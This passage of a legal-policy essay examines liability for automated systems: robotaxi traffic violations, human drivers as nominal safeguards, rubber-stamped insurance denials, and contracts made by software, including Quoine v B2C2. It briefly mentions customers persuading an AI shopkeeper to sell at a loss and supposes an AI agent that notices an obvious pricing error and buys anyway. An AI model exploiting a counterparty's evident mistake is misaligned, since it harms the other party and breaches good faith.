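On these figures, tickets per car rose by about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the fleet counts are minimums and cover the whole Bay Area, while the tickets come only from San Francisco. The rate for cars working in the city is therefore probably higher. The rate would also change if operators moved cars into or out of the city, even if the cars parked the same way as before.

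The fines cost about $2 per car per day at the 2026 pace. Ottenheimer (2026), in *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites*, reaches nearly the same figure and notes that it is cheaper than a garage near the waterfront. The fines come to about five cents a ride when spread over the million or more rides a month that Waymo was giving in California by September 2025. The figure for San Francisco is higher, since many of those rides were in Los Angeles, but still only cents. Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes.

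Austin, Texas, has a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026) reports $9,325 in parking fines there. The violations included 64 in tow-away zones and one for stopping in a disabled space.

Austin also penalises Waymo for passing stopped school buses, a moving violation that matters much more. Drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars received at least 24 of these citations in Austin, at $300 each, and the company paid on time. The school district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo declined.

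The citations add up to about $7,200. Suspending service for several hours every school day would presumably have cost Waymo far more in lost fares, so the fines gave it little financial reason to agree. But this isn't evidence that Waymo exploited a gap in the law, since Texas law made it answerable as the vehicles' owner and it did answer for the violations. A taxi company with human drivers could make the same calculation, although its drivers would have to worry about their own licences.

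### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's main reply to its critics is that its cars crash less often than human drivers do. A July 2026 study by IIHS, the insurers' research institute, supports this, and Axios (2026) called it some of the strongest evidence yet. The Assembly committee's 2026 paper counts 218 injury crashes, only seven of them serious, and two deaths reported to federal regulators for all autonomous vehicle companies since 2021. A CNN investigation found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but create new ones, including disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists (summarised in Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*).

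A good crash record is a strong reason to allow robotaxis, and the missing tickets probably did not hide an unusually dangerous fleet. But the record is weaker evidence that the cars obey the law, because most violations hurt nobody, and the school bus rule exists to prevent a rare disaster that may not show up in crash statistics for years.

Ludwick said in 2023 that "when we make an improvement once, that's fixed in our system", and the whole fleet gets better. A human driver who learns from a ticket improves only their own driving. If software fixes work this well, a prompt report to the company does more good than a fine, which is also roughly Ting's argument for the notice.

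NHTSA has questioned whether one such fix, for Waymo's school bus violations, worked. Waymo finished updating its software on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall the next month. The recall was a formal notice of a safety defect, and the software update was the repair. It covered 3,067 cars, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions. NHTSA opened its inquiry on November 6, 2026, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update.

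The update may still have helped. The fleet was growing, so violations per mile may have fallen, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden. NHTSA has not reached a finding. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, though that period includes the summer holidays. Still, the update evidently did not end the problem, and the promise that one fix would permanently correct the whole fleet looks too strong.

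### The order that took Waymo off California's freeways

Robotaxi companies avoided tickets in California, but the DMV still regulated them. Until April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which was too severe a penalty for an illegal U-turn. According to the Assembly committee, the DMV had acted against only two companies. They were Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021, and Cruise, which was owned by General Motors.

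Losing its permits hurt Cruise more than any traffic fine could have. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of showing investigators only the first part of the video. Cruise denied this. The company never regained permission to run cars without a human operator, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. But a DMV that can only withdraw permits will rarely do so. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews a few weeks before the crash, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

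The April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, hours, roads or weather conditions instead of closing it down. The rules have since affected Waymo. In April and May, its cars were involved in 13 incidents at construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. It paused freeway trips, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It resumed freeway service in late July after software updates.

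In the autumn, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. It called their repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the problem had recurred despite restrictions and corrections after similar incidents in May. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

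Waymo replied that the encounters on Highway 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway trips in its other markets while it reviewed its performance, and said it was working with the DMV to resume them. Its taxis still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It issued two recalls on the same day because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

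A DMV order barred Waymo from a whole category of road in its home state, a heavier penalty than a court would impose on a taxi driver for the same conduct. This is evidence against the claim that the lack of tickets put the companies above the law. But the DMV acted only after the violations had recurred for months. Judging by its public statement, it based the order on specific dangerous incidents, not on an accumulation of notices. Minor violations, such as the San Bruno U-turn, are still unlikely to lead to a penalty unless the DMV starts to count them.

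### A violation written into the software

The cases above could all be software errors, but Tesla's rolling stop was deliberate. In early 2022 the company recalled 53,822 cars running a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, because a feature let them pass through all-way stops, where every approaching road has a stop sign, without stopping. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the car did this only if it was moving at no more than 5.6 miles per hour, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or lower, and the system detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped as the law requires.

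Tesla agreed to the recall after meetings with NHTSA and disabled the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, denied there was any safety issue, saying the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the way was clear. Many human drivers do the same, but each risks a ticket. Tesla had made the choice not to stop in advance for every owner who switched the feature on.

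The recall report is the kind of document that the fifth rung requires, and it proves that engineers programmed the car to break a traffic rule. It doesn't prove that Tesla was exploiting the absence of a human driver, because the car had one. Full Self-Driving was a driver-assistance system that the person behind the wheel had to supervise at all times. If a police officer had seen the car roll through the junction, that person would have received the ticket, and Tesla would have paid nothing.

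## Does keeping a human nominally in charge shift the blame?

In the robotaxi cases, deployers could point out that no human acted. With Tesla's rolling stop, the deployer instead kept a human in the role that the law describes, and that person carries the liability. This is often fair, because the person really is in control. It becomes a problem when the person is only nominally in charge, formally driving the car or making the decision but with little real chance to exercise control.

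### What "Level 2" means

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for liability. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 system drives by itself under set conditions, so the human can read a book but must take over when the system signals.

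According to JURIST, a feature's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, not on how well it drives. A company that labels its system Level 2 therefore makes its customer the driver. A Level 3 label moves some of the responsibility to the company, and Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) reports that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 for that reason. But the label does not bind a criminal court, so a judge could still hold the owner of a Level 3 car responsible for a death that happened while the owner was reading, regardless of the manual's assurances.

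In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos into service in San Francisco, with employees behind the wheel but without the state permit for testing autonomous vehicles, which reportedly cost $150. California's DMV ordered Uber to stop the same day.

Uber replied that it needed no permit because a human was monitoring each car. State rules defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a human's "active physical control or monitoring". In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski said on Uber's behalf that its cars could not do this, and compared them to Teslas running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needed no permit. He denied that Uber was trying to "exploit some loophole in the law" and said the dispute was about the principle of treating similar technology alike.

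The comparison with Tesla had some force, but if a human monitor took a car outside California's testing rules, the rules would have covered almost no testing, because at the time they required a trained driver in the seat. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, according to ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco*, and Uber ended the trial after a week. Fortune (2017) reported that by March 2017 Uber was discussing an application with the DMV. Uber had put its cars on the road for that week by relying on the human's presence, and it had made that argument to a regulator, which is the third rung on the ladder of evidence.

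### Who answered for the death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to intervene if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept switching her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. Vasquez received no alert during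 that second. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez was therefore the main safeguard, and she was looking down. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was reading Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

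Uber's decisions had made inattention more likely to go unnoticed. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and another to log events. Uber then merged the two jobs, which let it run more cars. Managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars unless someone had reported a violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

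Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, but not Uber. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to a neighbouring county. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the question of the driver's liability to Maricopa County. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had left her alone in the car.

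Polk gave no reasons, so her letter does not show that Vasquez's presence protected Uber. Prosecutors rarely charge companies with homicide anyway. Uber still faced other consequences, as it quickly settled with Herzberg's family and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state.

California prosecutors made a similar choice in a case involving a privately owned car. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla, running on Autopilot, left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged only Aziz Riad, in what was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using partial automation. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He had faced more than seven years in prison but received probation, Fortune (2023) reports. Experts quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver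 wraps up* (2023) read the charges as a warning to drivers that they cannot rely on such systems. One victim's widow blamed both the driver and Tesla. Six months after the sentence, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to fix the system meant to keep Autopilot users attentive.

### The moral crumple zone

These drivers may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone is the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system fails, even if the operator had limited control over the failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and its maker at the operator's expense.

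Elish developed the idea from older accidents. Operators took much of the blame for the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, although a control-room light had misled them about a valve that was stuck open. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, and the crew had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at manual flying.

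The concept does not require anyone to have planned the result, so a case can fit it without being exploitation. It also depends on how little control the human had, which is debatable in the Tempe case. A police officer driving the same car at night could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, and Vasquez had a clear line of sight for the whole 5.6 seconds. Most attentive drivers would probably have braked in time. But *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly after the machine has been driving for a long time.

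### A jury divides the blame

Civil courts can split responsibility, which the Tempe prosecution did not do. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit and taking the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had both been standing beside the SUV.

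Tesla blamed McGee, with good reason. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking, and he later testified that reacting to a stop sign was his job, not the car's. But the pre-trial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), also sets out evidence against Tesla:

- The car detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither warned McGee nor braked.
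- McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park and out again.
- Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere.
- NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

An old Tesla commercial told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". This is almost a definition of a nominal human, which is awkward for a company that later relied on the driver's responsibility. However, there is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial. It was a boast about the technology, and it does not prove that Tesla kept drivers responsible in order to escape liability.

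In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) described the result as notice that a "blame the driver" strategy may not persuade juries. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

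Tesla argued in its post-trial motion that McGee was the "sole cause" of the injuries, and it took the case to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) made a fuller case. It argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented such reckless driving, that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard, and that carmakers will drop safety technology if juries punish them for not adding more. Braking for obstacles outside the lane might also have made cars stop suddenly for hazards that weren't there. The point about braking is fair, but it is a weaker answer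 to the complaint that Autopilot worked on the wrong roads, since Tesla itself had told drivers not to use it there.

Few such cases reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a Model S on Autopilot that had hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes settling as Tesla's usual pattern and mentions another settlement in June over a pedestrian's death.

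A human driver protects a company more if the driver is a customer rather than an employee. Uber would ordinarily have been vicariously liable for Vasquez's carelessness because she was its employee. McGee was a customer, and a carmaker is not liable for its customers' bad driving, so the victims had to prove that the car itself was defective.

### A robotaxi with a driver

Tesla's ride service in California uses people on the company's side of that line. Tesla began carrying passengers there in 2025 with a human behind the wheel and its Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system, doing much of the driving. It holds a charter permit, the kind limousine companies use. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, said in a statement quoted in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* that this permit lets "a human driver" drive "a traditional vehicle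 (not an AV)".

The person at the wheel of a Tesla "Robotaxi" in California is legally the driver, not a safety monitor. The state's autonomous vehicle rules start at Level 3, so Tesla has none of the reporting duties that Waymo has, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). If one of these cars makes an illegal U-turn, police can ticket the driver, and the DMV's new notices for driverless cars do not apply.

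Tesla has worked to keep this position. When the commission considered extending quarterly reports to Level 2 ride services, Tesla called the reports "burdensome", according to Electrek, a trade site often critical of the company. Tesla told the regulator that its cars need human drivers while defending its right to call the service "Robotaxi". Yet it had earlier advertised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which its cars could not deliver, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. The DMV brought a false advertising case, and Tesla renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

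Lobbying against the reports belongs on the fourth rung. Yet the Level 2 label appears accurate, because the cars do need a driver and Tesla cannot run them empty under its charter permit. If its drivers are employees, Tesla is also liable for their carelessness. It mainly gains secrecy. The public can compare Waymo's record with human driving but learns much less about Tesla's fleet, which does similar work with similar software.

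### A signature on an automated decision

The same arrangement exists in health insurance. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes a system at the insurer Cigna that compared diagnoses with approved treatments and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former official who helped conceive the system said that the team had thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

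That statement comes closer to the fifth rung than anything in the driving cases, because it suggests that the people who designed the process knew the rule might forbid it. But it is one person's recollection, and saving money on reviews was another obvious motive. Cigna said the tool was simple sorting software for common, low-cost procedures. Patients could still be left with the bill, although Cigna said the reviews came after treatment, so nobody was refused care.

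Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to continue. Another suit accuses UnitedHealth of cutting off elderly patients' nursing care based on an algorithm called nH Predict. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge in Minnesota let the breach of contract claim proceed because the insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would decide. Neither ruling settled how carefully a doctor must review a case. A California law in force since January 2025 reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed clinicians, but it sets no minimum review time, so rushed sign-offs could remain a problem.

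Keeping a human involved can take an employer outside the scope of New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, the law has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. But it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if its score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that no audit is necessary.

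Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not use the tools the law covers, may be breaking the law, or may have decided that their recruiters' involvement exempts them. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The study therefore shows that employers can easily avoid the law unobserved, but not how many did so on the ground that a human decides. The city's enforcement has not answered that question either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, where the state's auditors found at least 17 potential ones.

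The European Union's highest court closed a similar loophole in December 2023. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. In the case, SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. On that view, the applicant could obtain little from either company, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, had not made the decision.

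The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that companies could otherwise circumvent the rule by dividing the work between them. The test is how much the score actually influenced the decision, which national courts must determine, rather than who formally made it. A lender can still keep the process outside Article 22 by seriously weighing other evidence instead of merely passing the score along.

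### When supervision is real

Supervision can also work, as one example from the Tempe records shows. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted Vasquez that its software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Though inattentive, she responded quickly to that alert, but in the emergency the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. In an earlier incident, another Uber operator steered away from an oncoming car but hit a parked one.

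Tesla says its cars had one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, against one every 702,000 miles for American driving overall. Drivers use such systems disproportionately on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so the comparison makes Autopilot look safer than it is. Still, a human and a machine may well be safer together than either is alone. Having people fully review every routine insurance claim would also be slow and expensive, and sometimes pointless.

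In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring a human can then make matters worse, because it lends legitimacy to a flawed system and gives its owner somebody to blame. Green would require institutions to show evidence that their human supervisors catch errors before relying on them. Under that rule, Cigna would have had to justify its 1.2-second reviews, and Uber would have had to test whether one person could watch the road and log events at once.

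Uber made some of these changes itself after Herzberg's death. It removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and put a second employee back in the car. It also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact.

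## Is a company bound by the contracts its software makes?

Contract law gives a deployer much less reason to keep a nominal human in place than traffic and insurance rules do, because American legislatures decided about 25 years ago that software can make a contract while no human is watching. Most disputes now are over bargains that one side regrets.

### Agreement when nobody agrees

A contract normally needs an offer, an acceptance and an intention on both sides to be legally bound. Suppose a supermarket's stock program orders 500 crates of oranges from a wholesaler's sales program, which confirms the order. If nobody at either company knew of the order, it is hard to say who made the offer, who accepted it or who intended to be bound.

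Courts dealt with simpler versions of this problem decades ago. They judge a party's intention by what a reasonable person would take its conduct to mean. In a 1971 English case about a car park with an automatic ticket machine, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes the offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money. A year later, a US federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated, reasoning that a computer only follows the directions of its human programmers.

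Both courts found the assent in an earlier human decision to set up the machine. This reasoning works well when a human also fixed the terms, as with a car park's tariff. It is less convincing when a program picks the supplier, negotiates the price and accepts conditions that nobody at the company has seen. Lawyers have argued about such programs for decades, and the literature Kolt surveys includes a 1996 article called "Can Computers Make Contracts?"

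### What the statutes provide

Every American state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), another of the Uniform Law Commission's model statutes. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds "without review or action by an individual". That covers both a simple checkout page and an AI model that negotiates. According to the official comments, the drafters had in mind programs that stay within preset instructions, but they expected that AI might one day learn from experience and left courts room to read the definition accordingly.

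The main rule, in Section 14, is that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. (Ayres and Balkin quote Connecticut's version.) A person can also form a contract with a program by doing something they are free to refuse, such as pressing a "buy" button, if they know or should know that this will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

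Section 9 determines whose contract it is. An electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Under the comments, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, which is described as a tool. So the supermarket can't escape the orange order by saying that its program placed it. It could still try to show that the order was not its act, for instance because a hacker sent it.

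Section 10 lets a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 cancel the effect of the mistake if the seller's program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The shopper must notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract. But the right covers only errors that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it probably doesn't apply if the shopper's own AI agent orders 11. The law's assumption that a person places the order would then let the seller keep a sale that a human customer could have undone.

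The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, so long as the agents' action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act doesn't explain when an action is attributable, so that question is left to state law.

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Like the American statutes, it stops courts from rejecting a contract merely because no human reviewed each step. It attributes a system's action according to whatever procedure the parties agreed on, and otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional article, a party may not rely on an action of the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the relying party knew or should have known that it was unexpected. A model law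 binds nobody until a country enacts it, but this article addresses a problem that the American statutes leave to the general law of mistake.

### Ten bitcoins for one ether

The leading case on mistake in contracts between programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020. On April 19, 2017, B2C2, a company that trades cryptocurrencies by algorithm, sold 309.25 ether for about 3,092.5 bitcoins in 13 trades on Quoine's exchange. It received about 10 bitcoins per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04.

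Nobody had planned this. Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords but failed to update its own trading program, which made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, the standing offers that keep a market liquid. The program stopped placing new orders, and the list of open orders slowly emptied. The two buyers had borrowed ether from Quoine. As the list thinned, the exchange's software calculated that their collateral was too low and automatically bought ether at the best available price to repay the loans.

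B2C2's program normally set its price from other people's orders. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins so that it could keep running when there were too few orders. On April 19 the fallback became the lowest price on the exchange.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although under its terms a filled order was "irreversible". B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's central defence was unilateral mistake, under which a court treats a contract as void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. The buyers had plainly not meant to pay 250 times the market price, so the dispute was about what B2C2 knew. No human at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened.

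Quoine asked the trial judge to imagine the two sides meeting on an exchange floor that day. The judge found this wholly artificial because both had chosen to trade by algorithm, and instead looked at what Boonen had in mind when writing the program. The program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so every price it quoted followed from choices Boonen had already made.

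A majority of the Court of Appeal also looked to the programmer. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* summarises the majority's reasoning as being that the parameters a programmer sets bind the algorithm. But the majority extended the relevant period. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that a court should consider what the programmer knew from the writing of the program until the making of the contract. The mistaken party must show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and that the programmer set out to take advantage of this. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, the defence also succeeds if the programmer or user later learns of a likely mistake and leaves the program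 running to profit from it.

Boonen passed this test, and Quoine lost the contract claim. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he never thought anyone would trade at that price. The choice was opportunistic, because B2C2 stood to profit if such a trade happened, but "in no respect sinister". Asia Law Network also points to an email from Boonen headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which one would not expect from someone who had planned to exploit the failure.

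Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have set the trades aside. He asked what would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the market circumstances, and thought any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The dissent identifies the real weakness of the majority's rule. A human dealer who received an offer of 10 bitcoins for one ether would have known that it was an error, and that knowledge could have undone the bargain. B2C2 kept the bargain because a program had taken the dealer's place. This is a gap in the law by the test of whether somebody would have had to answer for an employee who did the same thing. On the judge's findings, though, B2C2 benefited from the gap without setting out to exploit it. A programmer who deliberately set prices to catch a broken exchange would lose even under the majority's rule, if the other side could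 prove that purpose.

### When no programmer chose the price

The majority's rule fits learned systems poorly, because nobody writes their prices into the program. A court could ask Boonen why the program contained the number 10. In 2025 Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a small shop in its office, and customers persuaded it to sell goods at a loss, at prices nobody at Anthropic had chosen. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the episode among recent pricing failures.

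A learned system also divides the programmer's role among several companies. One trains the model, another adapts it, and a third deploys it with a few lines of instructions. All three may know nothing about a particular trade, and each can truthfully deny having planned to exploit a mistake. Under the majority's test, the more a system decides for itself, the less likely it is that any relevant human knew of the other side's error, and the more likely the deployer is to keep its windfall.

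An AI agent's record of its own reasoning could show that it noticed an absurd price, inferred an error and bought anyway. If the agent is legally only a tool, a court that follows the majority would have to ignore that evidence unless a human had read the record. The trial judge anticipated some of this difficulty and said the law might need to develop for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

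Mance's test avoids these problems because it depends on how the trade would have looked to a reasonable trader, regardless of which machine made it. UNCITRAL's optional article works similarly. Both are easy to apply when the price is 250 times the market price, but much harder when it is 30% below, which could be a mistake, a promotion or the result of good haggling.

### Keeping the good bargains and undoing the bad ones

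A deployer would ideally hold customers to every deal that suits it and cancel the rest. Three arguments might help it cancel.

A company can argue that its software exceeded its authority. Kolt gives the example of an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment, which leaves unclear which platforms and methods the user has approved. A company is generally bound by a human agent's acts if it led outsiders to believe the agent could perform them, even if it had secretly forbidden them. The American definition of agency requires the agent to be a person, so this doctrine doesn't strictly apply to software. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act reaches much the same result by treating the program's act as the company's own, and a seller that puts a bot on its sales page with the power to quote prices will struggle to disown the quotes. Disputes over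 chatbots that misstate a company's policies are related, but in those cases the customer relied on a false statement rather than an offer.

The deployer can instead plead mistake. In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a business hands its sales to an AI agent, which sells a product for half its value. American contract law generally lets a party out of a contract it made by mistake if the mistake is basic and material, the party did not bear the risk of it, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. A buyer who paid half price may well have thought the product was on sale. A company that chose an unreliable agent to save on wages also looks like it took the risk.

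Some sellers accept the contracts their software makes, even when it makes mistakes. Desai and Riedl describe an entrepreneur who used AI tools to set up an online shop, produce its advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, the owner honoured them and kept testing it to prevent more errors.

A company may escape a contract more reliably through its own terms than through either argument. Quoine relied on a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The trial judge held that the notice had never become part of the contract, but a properly incorporated clause might have succeeded. A company that writes the terms for everyone on its platform can reserve a right to cancel that its customers lack. Shops run by people use similar clauses, so this advantage comes more from bargaining power than from a legal gap created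 by software.

### Can an agent click "I agree"?

The remaining argument concerns terms of service, especially arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. American courts enforce online terms if the user had reasonably conspicuous notice of them and clearly showed agreement. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to enforce an arbitration clause against a customer of the fitness company ClassPass because the sign-up pages did not meet this standard. It reached a similar result two months later in a case against JustAnswer, a question-and-answer service.

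In these rulings, courts examined the size, colour and placement of text, which affect whether a human notices it. An AI agent may read every word of a notice that a human would miss, or click past one that any human would see. A customer could therefore say that they never saw the terms their agent accepted. A business could say the same when a supplier invokes terms that the business's purchasing agent clicked through.

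Section 14 weakens this argument because it lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. The argument is weaker still when the company knows the terms. In 2004 a federal appeals court in New York held the internet company Verio to the terms of a database that its software queried automatically every day, because Verio knew those terms. The question is harder when no human knew the terms. A court might then attribute the agent's click to its user or require notice to a human, and neither ClassPass nor Verio settles which.

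### Who pays when a shopping agent buys the wrong thing?

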